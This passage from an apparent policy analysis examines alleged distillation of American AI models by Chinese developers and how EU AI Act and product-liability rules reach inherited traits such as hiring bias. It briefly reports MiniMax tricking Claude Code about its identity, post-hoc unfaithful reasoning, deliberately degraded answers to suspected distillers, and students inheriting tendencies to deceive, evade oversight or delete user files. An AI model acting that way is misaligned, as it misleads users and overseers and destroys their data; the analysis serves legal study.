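China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies use on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* points out in a note that an earlier ministry statement also both denied distillation and defended it. The two positions are compatible, since distillation can be common without every accusation being true. In talks in July, Chinese officials were reportedly open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names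 six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Some Chinese researchers openly describe distilling American models. Reuters found a November 2024 paper in which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training text for smaller Qwen models.

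These papers show that Chinese teams have trained models on OpenAI's outputs. They don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts, or that the companies' leading models were trained on the same data. Outsiders have to rely on the American companies and agencies for evidence of fraudulent accounts, and these have published their conclusions and some of their methods but not the underlying records. DeepSeek's statement that it added no synthetic data to V3's training covers only the base model, so it doesn't rule out distillation at a later stage. The agencies' only claim about Beijing's role is that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

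American developers also train on data from Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that the US company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The agencies allege that Moonshot, based in Beijing, trained the earlier Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's outputs. If so, and if Kimi K2.5 kept some of what Kimi K2 had learned, Inkling may have inherited traits from GPT-4o.

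### Whether the safeguards carry over

Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, but gives no test results. White House official Michael Kratsios wrote in an April memo, quoted by ASIS International, that distillers can deliberately strip out security protocols. No one seems to have published a test that isolates the effect of distillation on the safety behaviour of a model allegedly made this way.

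A student model's caution probably depends far more on its own developer's safety training than on the teacher. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests if its training text contains such refusals, but the developers that Anthropic accuses mostly wanted coding and tool use, so they would have collected few refusals. Some safeguards are also separate from the teacher model. Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous biology requests, for example, and a student can't learn what these do from answers about code.

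Hidden inheritance is less likely because the Chinese developers can't start from the American companies' unpublished weights. But some of the alleged methods could create new visible traits. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. As with the owl-loving teacher, that habit would come from the instructions given to Claude, not from Claude's usual behaviour.

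DeepSeek also reportedly asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Reasoning made up afterwards can easily be unfaithful. The Code of Practice's example of training data that a developer might filter out is unfaithful reasoning.

American companies could also plant traits on purpose. The agencies recommend that these companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the text is less useful for training. The Next Web objects that customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. If the method works, the student model's users will also get worse answers, including any in the EU. Anthropic is developing its own countermeasures and aims to avoid degrading the product for legitimate customers.

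### When EU rules bind a foreign developer

Suppose Company D, based in Shanghai, buys 29 billion tokens of an American model's replies through a proxy service. D trains a general-purpose model partly on those replies and sells access to it in the EU. In its training summary, D says it used synthetic data but doesn't name the model that produced it.

The AI Act's rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2(1)(a)). D must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it releases the model (Article 54). The representative checks that D has prepared its documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that D is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.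 The representative could therefore give the AI Office information from inside the EU, but it may know only what D chooses to tell it.

D doesn't need a representative if the model has no systemic risk and D releases it under a free and open-source licence with public weights. This exemption matters because Chinese developers release many of their models openly. When the exemption applies, the training summary may be the only document in which D has to identify the teacher, as with Company B's student.

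Whether a summary is due yet also depends on when the model entered the EU market. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so if R1 was on the EU market by then, its summary isn't due until August 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so it would have had to publish a summary as soon as it offered the model in the EU.

Breaking the teacher's terms of use isn't in itself a breach of the AI Act. The terms are a contract, which the teacher's developer would have to enforce in a civil court, perhaps together with a claim for theft of trade secrets. The Act requires D to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but that law protects human creations, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's replies qualify. D's likely breach of the Act is therefore leaving the field blank. If the teacher is on the EU market, D had to name it, whether or not it had permission to use the replies.

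### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can start with an informal discussion with D. Under Article 91, the Commission can then formally request D's documentation and any other information it needs to check D's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office could ask D for a list of every model that wrote training text, along with the invoices and the programs that sent the prompts. A false answer would be a separate offence, possibly easier to prove than the omission in the summary.

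If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or have independent experts do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level. An evaluation can show how D's model behaves, but not necessarily where that behaviour came from.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require D to correct the breach, in this case by completing the summary. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require D to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall over one missing name would almost certainly be disproportionate, and recalling an open model would do little about copies already downloaded.

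Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if D broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Fortune put Moonshot's annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million in the spring, so a company of that size would face the €15 million limit. The Commission must consider the seriousness and duration of the breach, and it would normally fine far less than the maximum for an incomplete form. If D had no assets in the EU, the Commission might struggle to collect the fine, and the threat of losing access to the EU market would probably matter more.

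No known enforcement step since 2 August 2026 concerns distillation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and its latest reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety incidents. The closest step is an investigation into training summaries, reported by Euractiv, which could cover teacher models that the summaries don't name. As of early December, the EU seems to have made no official statement on the accusations against the Chinese developers.

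### Proving an undeclared teacher

The teacher model's developer has the best evidence that someone collected the model's replies. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is strong circumstantial evidence if the records are accurate, but it shows only that the replies reached someone, not that a particular student model learned from them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, so an investigator would want to check the records independently.

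The student's own behaviour is weaker evidence. A model that introduces itself as Claude may have learned to do so from Claude's replies or from the many chatbot conversations on the web. D could also remove the name from the data before training. The agencies report that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. Such a trick might keep the teacher's name out of the replies.

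An investigator could also measure how similar D's model is to each suspected teacher, for instance by checking whether they make the same unusual mistakes. Models trained on similar web pages share many mistakes anyway, so the investigator would need unrelated models for comparison. Testing many possible teachers also produces false matches. If a test wrongly reports a match 5% of the time and the investigator tries ten teachers, the chance of at least one false match is

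1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

assuming the tests are independent. A match of this kind would justify a request for information, but hardly a fine.

A watermark in the teacher's text would be more reliable. The teacher's developer uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two equal groups, in a different way for each context, and makes the model choose slightly more often from the first group. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. Suppose D's model chooses from the first group 51% of the time, where an unrelated model would do so 50% of the time. Over 100,000 tokens, the standard error is

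√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0016

so the one-point excess is more than six standard errors. If the tokens are independent, chance would produce such a result less than once in a billion tests. But the teacher's developer must have added the watermark before D collected the replies, and D can weaken it by having another model reword them. The agencies also report that distillers check the quality of the replies to detect countermeasures. Article 50(2) of the Act requires many generative AI systems to mark their outputs as artificial, but such a mark doesn't have to identify the model or survive training.

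The strongest proof would be finding the same long replies in both D's training data and the American company's logs, since two sources almost never produce several hundred identical words by coincidence. But each company has only half of the evidence. The AI Office can demand D's data, if D still has it. It probably can't force the American company to provide its logs, because the power to request information is meant for checking the recipient's own compliance. The company might offer them, though. D could still claim that it found the replies in a free public dataset. In that case, it would have had to name the dataset but not the teacher model. To rebut this claim, the investigator would have to show that nobody had published the replies before D trained on them.

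Documents and insiders could provide simpler proof of distillation than tests would. Reuters found much of its evidence in papers, patents and job advertisements, and Alibaba's researchers named their teacher models in published work. The AI Office could compare such publications with a company's training summaries.

### Who can complain

Article 89(2) gives system providers the right to complain to the AI Office that a model's provider has broken the rules. A European bank that built D's model into its customer service chatbot could complain that D's summary doesn't name a teacher model. The bank would have to state the facts, the provisions involved and its reasons for suspecting a breach. But it depends on D's model and may not want to make a complaint that could lead to the model's withdrawal.

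The scientific panel can send the AI Office an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The panel would need evidence of dangerous behaviour, or of capabilities close to those of the leading models. A missing teacher's name isn't enough, but a suspected link to a very strong teacher could help show such capabilities.

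The Act gives the teacher's developer no explicit right to complain as a wronged competitor, but the developer can still send its evidence to the AI Office, which may investigate without a complaint. The developer might also claim the right to complain that Article 89(2) gives downstream providers. Article 3(68) defines that term broadly enough to include a company that builds its own model into its own product, as Anthropic does with the Claude app, and Article 89(2) doesn't expressly require the complainant to use the model it complains about. The AI Office might reject this reading, because the right presumably exists for companies that depend on someone else's model.

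A complaint from an American developer would also have to concern something the Act protects. Just Security argues for government action to preserve American leadership in AI and keep extracted capabilities from the Chinese military. Neither aim is a reason for the AI Office to act, but a false training summary or a systemic risk would be.

The American developers also have reason to be cautious about complaining, because neither OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 nor Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 names all the model's teachers. If either company complained that D had left out its teacher's name, D could reply that the company's own summary leaves out names in the same section.

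## An inherited trait causes harm in a product

Suppose a software company sells a tool that uses a general-purpose model, S, to rank job applicants. S's developer trained it from scratch, partly on replies from a stronger model, T. T described people with foreign names a little less favourably than others with the same qualifications, and S learned to do the same. A consultancy then fine-tuned S on 30,000 old applications, using far less than a third of S's original training compute, and sold the result to the software company. A supermarket chain uses the tool to hire shop assistants and rejects an applicant with a Turkish name whom the tool would have shortlisted under a local name.

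T is a systemic-risk model and S is not. The AI Act gives each of the five companies different duties, depending on what it made or used.

### Five companies and their duties

T's provider must document T, publish a training summary for it, and assess its systemic risks. S's provider must document S and publish a training summary, which must name T if T is on the market. S's provider doesn't have to test S for prejudice, because S isn't a systemic-risk model.

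The consultancy stayed below the one-third threshold, so it has no duties under Chapter V. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes such a modifier as "solely an AI system provider", but that assumes the modifier sells a finished product. The consultancy sells only a model, so it isn't a system provider either.

The software company has the heaviest duties. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses of AI, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system. The supermarket chain is a deployer, meaning a company that uses an AI system in its work. It must follow the software company's instructions, have competent staff oversee the tool, tell applicants that it uses the tool, and report serious incidents.

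A deployer can also become a provider. Under *Article 25* of the Act, this happens if the chain puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it, or uses an AI system that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Opinions differ on how little use meets the last condition. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes a provider as soon as its HR department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if staff check the result by hand. CERRE considers a milder case, in which HR staff rank candidates themselves but have a general assistant summarise and compare their CVs. It finds the answer unclear and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. An inherited bias could do harm in either case, since an applicant could miss out on the job because of a low score or a summary that leaves out their strengths.

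### What the software company can find out

Article 53(1)(b) requires S's provider to give system providers information about S. Annex XII lists the minimum, including the tasks S is meant for, its architecture and size, its licence, how to integrate it, and the type and provenance of its training data. Under "provenance", S's provider should at least tell the software company that another model wrote some of the data. The list doesn't include bias test results, but the information must also give system providers a good understanding of S's capabilities and limitations. A known prejudice is surely a limitation, but S's provider can't disclose one it hasn't noticed.

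T's provider has the same duty, but only towards what the Act, as quoted by the European Commission, calls "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" T. S's developer collected T's replies and trained on them, but it didn't integrate T into anything, and the finished tool runs without T. So T's provider could discover that T rates foreign names lower, warn every company that builds a product on T, and lawfully tell S's developer nothing. If S's developer also sells a chatbot that runs on T, it can ask for T's documentation as an integrator, and nothing in the Act stops it from using what it learns to test S.

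If S's provider released S as open source, the provider doesn't have to supply the Annex XII information. The consultancy doesn't have to either, because it isn't a model provider.

Article 25(4) partly fills these gaps for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system and any company that supplies components, tools or services for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The consultancy therefore has a duty under the Act despite the one-third rule. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

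This rule is harder to apply to T's provider, because S's developer bought T's replies before the software company was involved. If the software company had bought the replies and trained S on them itself, it could fairly argue that it needed a written agreement with T's provider, since Recital 88 of the Act mentions services that a system provider uses for model training.

Article 25(2) doesn't help either. It obliges a system's original provider to cooperate with a company that later becomes the provider by changing the system. Hacker and Holweg conclude that this duty doesn't arise when someone creates an entirely new model, and they think distillation generally creates one.

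### The high-risk duties on bias

Article 10 of the Act requires the software company to examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against any it finds. It must also keep track of where the data came from. It isn't clear whether "training data" here includes the text that S's developer used long before the company chose S. If it does, the company has to examine data it has never seen. If it doesn't, the company only has to examine the consultancy's 30,000 applications, which don't contain the bias, and its own test data.

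The software company can find the bias without knowing anything about T. It takes 1,000 CVs, submits each one twice with only the name changed, and counts the cases in which the tool shortlists just one version. If it shortlists only the local name 90 times and only the foreign name 50 times, the difference in standard errors is

(90 − 50) / √(90 + 50) ≈ 3.4

A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. This makes recruitment bias an unusually easy inherited trait for the law to deal with. Legislators knew that hiring tools might discriminate and named the problem, so somebody has to look for it. The law doesn't require a similar test of whether an office assistant deletes files too readily, unless the assistant falls into a high-risk category.

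But the software company doesn't have to run the test yet. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the postponement at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Under the Act's transitional rules, a tool already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly.

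Once the duties apply, changing the model could raise the question again. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, which changes the tool's accuracy considerably. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the vendor anticipated such updates in its original conformity assessment, the check it carries out before release. A vendor that described its update plans broadly could replace S with a successor trained on a different teacher without a new assessment. It would still have to manage the tool's risks, but it might not think to repeat the test with the names.

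### Whether T's provider has to think about students

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the value chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. T's provider belongs to the first group because it released T, but the list doesn't include a role for a company whose model was used to train another company's model.

Even so, T's provider arguably must take students into account. Article 55 obliges it to assess systemic risks that may stem from the use of T. Writing training text for another model is a use, and Samwald and colleagues define "use" in the Code as use by the signatory "or other actors". The Act also defines a systemic risk as one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", and distillation can spread a trait widely. If 20 developers each train a student on T's replies, each student is built into 30 hiring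 tools, and each tool ranks 10,000 applicants a year, T's prejudice could affect six million applications a year.

T's provider could hardly argue that this was unforeseeable. Anthropic has written that training on a model's outputs often transfers that model's propensities, and American developers have complained for much of 2026 that others distil their models on an industrial scale.

For the hiring bias, though, the argument probably fails. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can be biased about names. The phrase about the value chain is part of the definition, so it sets a condition that a risk must meet and doesn't create a separate duty to follow T's text wherever it goes. Samwald and colleagues mention licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers as partners with whom signatories should cooperate, but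 not developers who train new models on the outputs.

The argument is much stronger if the trait is a tendency to deceive or evade oversight. Every signatory must analyse the risk of loss of control, which covers deception and models that autonomously create or improve other models. If T had such a tendency, its provider should consider whether students could acquire it. The provider could test T more thoroughly, warn customers who buy replies in bulk, or filter what it sells them, but it couldn't test students it doesn't know about.

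### Whether an incident report would lead back to T

Unlawful discrimination in hiring counts as a serious incident under the Act, because the definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Once the high-risk rules apply, the software company must report the incident to a national authority under Article 73. S's provider has no such duty, because Article 55 covers only systemic-risk models.

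T's provider has a reporting duty. If it has signed the Code, it must report when its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the harm, which could include involvement through a student. The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of that involvement. Signatories must look out for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for others to report them, but a newspaper story about a supermarket's hiring tool would probably not mention T, or even S.

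Suppose instead that S is a systemic-risk model and its provider has signed the Code. The provider has 15 days to send the AI Office an initial report on the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and S's part in it. While the incident remains unresolved, the provider sends updates at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved and must contain a root cause analysis. The analysis describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, "including the inputs used" and any safety measures that failed or were circumvented.

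The list doesn't mention training data, so a provider could claim to have described the cause by writing that the tool received a CV with a Turkish name and S scored it lower. But under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum list, and signatories must investigate the causes of incidents to improve their risk assessments. A provider that took this duty seriously would run the 1,000 pairs of CVs on earlier versions of the model.

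| Finished tool | S without the consultancy's fine-tuning | S before training on T's replies | Likely source of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap | no gap | no gap | the consultancy's data |
| gap | gap | no gap | T's replies |
| gap | gap | gap | S's other training data |

Only S's provider can run the third test, and only if it kept a copy of S from before that stage. If it mixed T's replies into the training from the start, no such copy exists. Finding the same prejudice in T wouldn't prove that S inherited it, because both may have learned it separately from the many prejudiced texts people have written about foreigners. S's provider could also check T's replies directly by tallying how they describe people with different names.

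The Code requires the provider to name the model involved in the incident, but not that model's teacher. Even if the analysis points to T, the Code does not require S's provider to tell T's provider. The AI Office could tell T's provider, and would have good reason to, because other students of T may have learned the same trait.

### Compensation for the applicant

The rejected applicant wants compensation, which the AI Act doesn't provide. The supermarket chain is the easiest company to sue. EU equality law prohibits hiring discrimination based on ethnic origin, and if the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the chain must prove that it didn't discriminate. It can't defend itself by showing that it trusted the software.

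Hacker and Holweg describe liability under non-discrimination law as strict, meaning it doesn't depend on fault. They point out that the EU directives date from the 2000s and don't settle who is liable when several companies contributed to an algorithm's decision. In their view, the provider and the deployer of an unmodified model are typically both liable for its discriminatory output. If someone has substantially modified the model, they think the original provider is liable only if the original model produces the same or very similar discrimination. They limit liability this way because otherwise everyone who contributed would be liable, "up to the electricity provider".

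S shows the bias without the consultancy's changes, so by their reasoning S's provider shares liability with the chain, and the chain can recover from that provider what it had to pay. They don't apply the test to a teacher. A court would probably go no further back than S's provider, because if a substantial modification can end an earlier provider's responsibility, training a new model from scratch should end it more easily. But T also shows the bias, so a court that looked only at whether the models behave alike might hold T's provider liable too.

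The applicant could also sue under national tort law, which usually requires proof that the defendant breached a duty of care. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to look to the AI Act when they define such duties. They also think a breach of the Act can be a ground for damages in countries such as Germany, whose civil code allows claims for breaches of laws that protect individuals. Such a claim wouldn't help against T's provider if the provider has met all its duties for T.

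A German judgment from 2013 shows how a company can become liable for outputs it didn't choose. In *Autocomplete*, the Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew that its search box was adding defamatory suggestions to a name users typed in. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to language models, including those that other companies have fine-tuned. If the applicant's lawyer sends the results of the paired test to S's provider, that provider can no longer plead ignorance. A letter to T's provider might oblige it to correct T, but T's provider can't correct S.

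The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to make such claims easier. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal potentially "hasty and ill-conceived" and want the proposal revived, since claimants will struggle to prove fault in a long value chain. The applicant might have used the directive to get evidence from the software company. It would have been less useful against T's provider, because T is not a high-risk system.

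### The new Product Liability Directive

Because the Commission's Guidelines don't apply to liability law, the one-third rule has no authority in a claim for damages. The most important EU law for claims about defective software is the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm from defective products even if the manufacturer was not at fault.

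Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, text from shortly before publication). The preamble also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

For the rejected applicant, however, the directive is nearly useless, because it covers only a few kinds of damage.

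| What the inherited trait leads to | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| An employer rejects an applicant because of her name | none, since discrimination alone doesn't count |
| The applicant develops a medically recognised depression | possible, if she proves the link |
| An assistant deletes a family's photos | yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| An assistant deletes a shop's customer accounts | none, since the shop uses the data professionally |
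| A chatbot reveals private messages | none for the loss of privacy alone |
| A chatbot gives advice that injures its user | yes |
| A chatbot gives advice that loses its user money | none for purely economic loss |

The directive protects data less than other property. If a freelance photographer uses one laptop for work and family life, she can claim for damage to the laptop, but not for damage to a folder of pictures she uses for both.

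The case of the deleted photos is a better test of the directive. Suppose another company builds a home assistant on S, and S has also inherited from T a tendency to delete things too readily. A customer asks the assistant to tidy up her storage, and it erases ten years of family photos.

She can sue the assistant's manufacturer and S's provider, the latter as the manufacturer of a defective component. The directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product, so S should qualify. The preamble mentions AI systems but not models, and it excludes "mere source code", so S's provider might argue that the directive doesn't cover S. Hacker and Holweg read the directive as covering models too, which seems right, since the assistant uses S to generate its output whenever it runs.

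If S's provider is outside the EU, the customer can also sue the importer of S or the provider's authorised representative. That could include the representative whom the AI Act requires foreign providers to appoint, who may not have expected this liability.

The open-source exception is narrower than the one in the AI Act because it covers only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published S for anyone to use, the customer can't sue the university, but the assistant's manufacturer remains liable for S's defects. If a company published S for free to attract customers to its paid services, a court might well find that it acted commercially.

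### Proving the defect

The customer must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and most people would expect a tidying assistant not to erase their photos. A line in the instructions about occasional deletions wouldn't change this, because a warning can't make a defective product safe.

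The directive also makes the claim easier to prove. Once the customer has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that the defect or link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the assistant works internally. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

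So the customer never has to know that T exists or prove that the assistant inherited its habit from T, which is the hardest thing to prove about an inherited trait. The defendants also can't reduce what they owe her by blaming T's provider, because under Article 13 a third party's contribution doesn't lower a manufacturer's liability.

S's provider might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. It escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow discovery, either at release or while it still controlled S. Existing knowledge counts even if the provider hadn't read it. Cloud and colleagues published the number-sequence experiments in July 2025, and Dang and colleagues have since shown how to test an agent for destructive choices. This defence should fail for a common habit. It is more likely to succeed for a fault that appears only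 in circumstances nobody had thought to test, though a provider can't rely on the fault being expensive to find.

Another rule may be of only limited help to victims of inherited traits. A court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The European Union wrote this rule with products such as life-sustaining medical devices in mind. Copies of the same version of S could plausibly form a series, but two students of the same teacher are unlikely to if different companies trained them on different data.

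### Whether T is a component of S

The customer might also want to sue T's provider, which may be the richest company in the chain. To succeed, she would have to show that T, or the text it generated, is a defective component.

T is a product, but it isn't in S. The directive also counts related services as components, meaning digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. S would keep working if T's provider switched T off, so T isn't a related service.

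The replies are a more interesting candidate. In the preamble, the European Union states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files, which is what training text appears to be. However, the definition of a component includes intangible items and raw materials, and the preamble discusses cases "where the component itself is a product", which suggests that some components are not products. A claimant could argue that T's replies are a component of S even though S's developer turned them into adjustments to S's weights, just as flour is an ingredient of bread even though baking changes it completely.

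Even if a court accepted the comparison, the customer would have to show that the replies were defective. A plan for logging test results, with nothing destructive in it, is safe to read and becomes dangerous only when somebody trains a model on it. Many providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. T's provider would also have a defence under Article 11, because a component's manufacturer isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the product that contains it. Training S on T's replies was a design decision by S's developer.

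The claim against T's provider would therefore probably fail. It would be stronger if S's developer had started from T's published weights, because S would then contain an altered version of T. In that case, T's provider would be liable if it released the weights commercially and T already had the habit at that time.

### Modified models

The consultancy is more legally exposed under the directive than under the AI Act, because a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer.

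Hacker and Holweg want "substantial modification" to mean the same in both laws, so that a new provider under the AI Act is automatically a new manufacturer under the directive. A company would then need only one assessment. But they combine this shared definition with their own test for new providers, based on risk as well as compute. If a court combined it with the Commission's one-third compute threshold instead, nearly every company that fine-tunes a model would escape liability as a modifier, however dangerous the result.

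The directive doesn't require that outcome. It refers first to product safety law, and lawyers can disagree about which law that is. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a change is substantial if the original risk assessment didn't foresee it, it creates or increases a hazard, and the consumer didn't make it. Fine-tuning that makes an assistant delete photos would easily meet this test, however much compute it used. Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act takes precedence as the more specific law. The Act's definition of a substantial modification has no compute threshold either, but it was written for high-risk systems with a conformity assessment, which neither S nor the home assistant has. If no product safety rule sets a threshold, the directive's own definition applies, which also depends on changes in function and risk.

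The consultancy may be liable as a manufacturer even if its changes to S are not a substantial modification. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name on it, which covers a consultancy that sells the modified S under its own brand.

The consultancy's best defence is that the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. It can't point to such a part if it trained all of S's weights. If it used LoRA, it can switch off the small add-on it trained and repeat the test. If S still deletes photos, it had that behaviour before the consultancy trained it.

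Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models, so that the original remains available for this kind of comparison. A provider that hadn't deposited its model would have to prove that the model didn't have the fault. They accept that this presumption would need new legislation. The repository would be useful for teacher models too, because a company that retires T after two years also removes the best means of checking whether T had the habit.

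Whoever compensates the customer can try to recover the money from the other liable companies under national law. The directive rules this out where a manufacturer built in defective software from a micro or small enterprise and had agreed by contract not to recover money from it. S's provider has a right of recovery against T's provider only if T's provider is also liable to the customer. If not, S's provider would have to rely on any contract it has for the replies. A developer that collected the replies through fraudulent accounts would have a weak basis for complaining about their quality.
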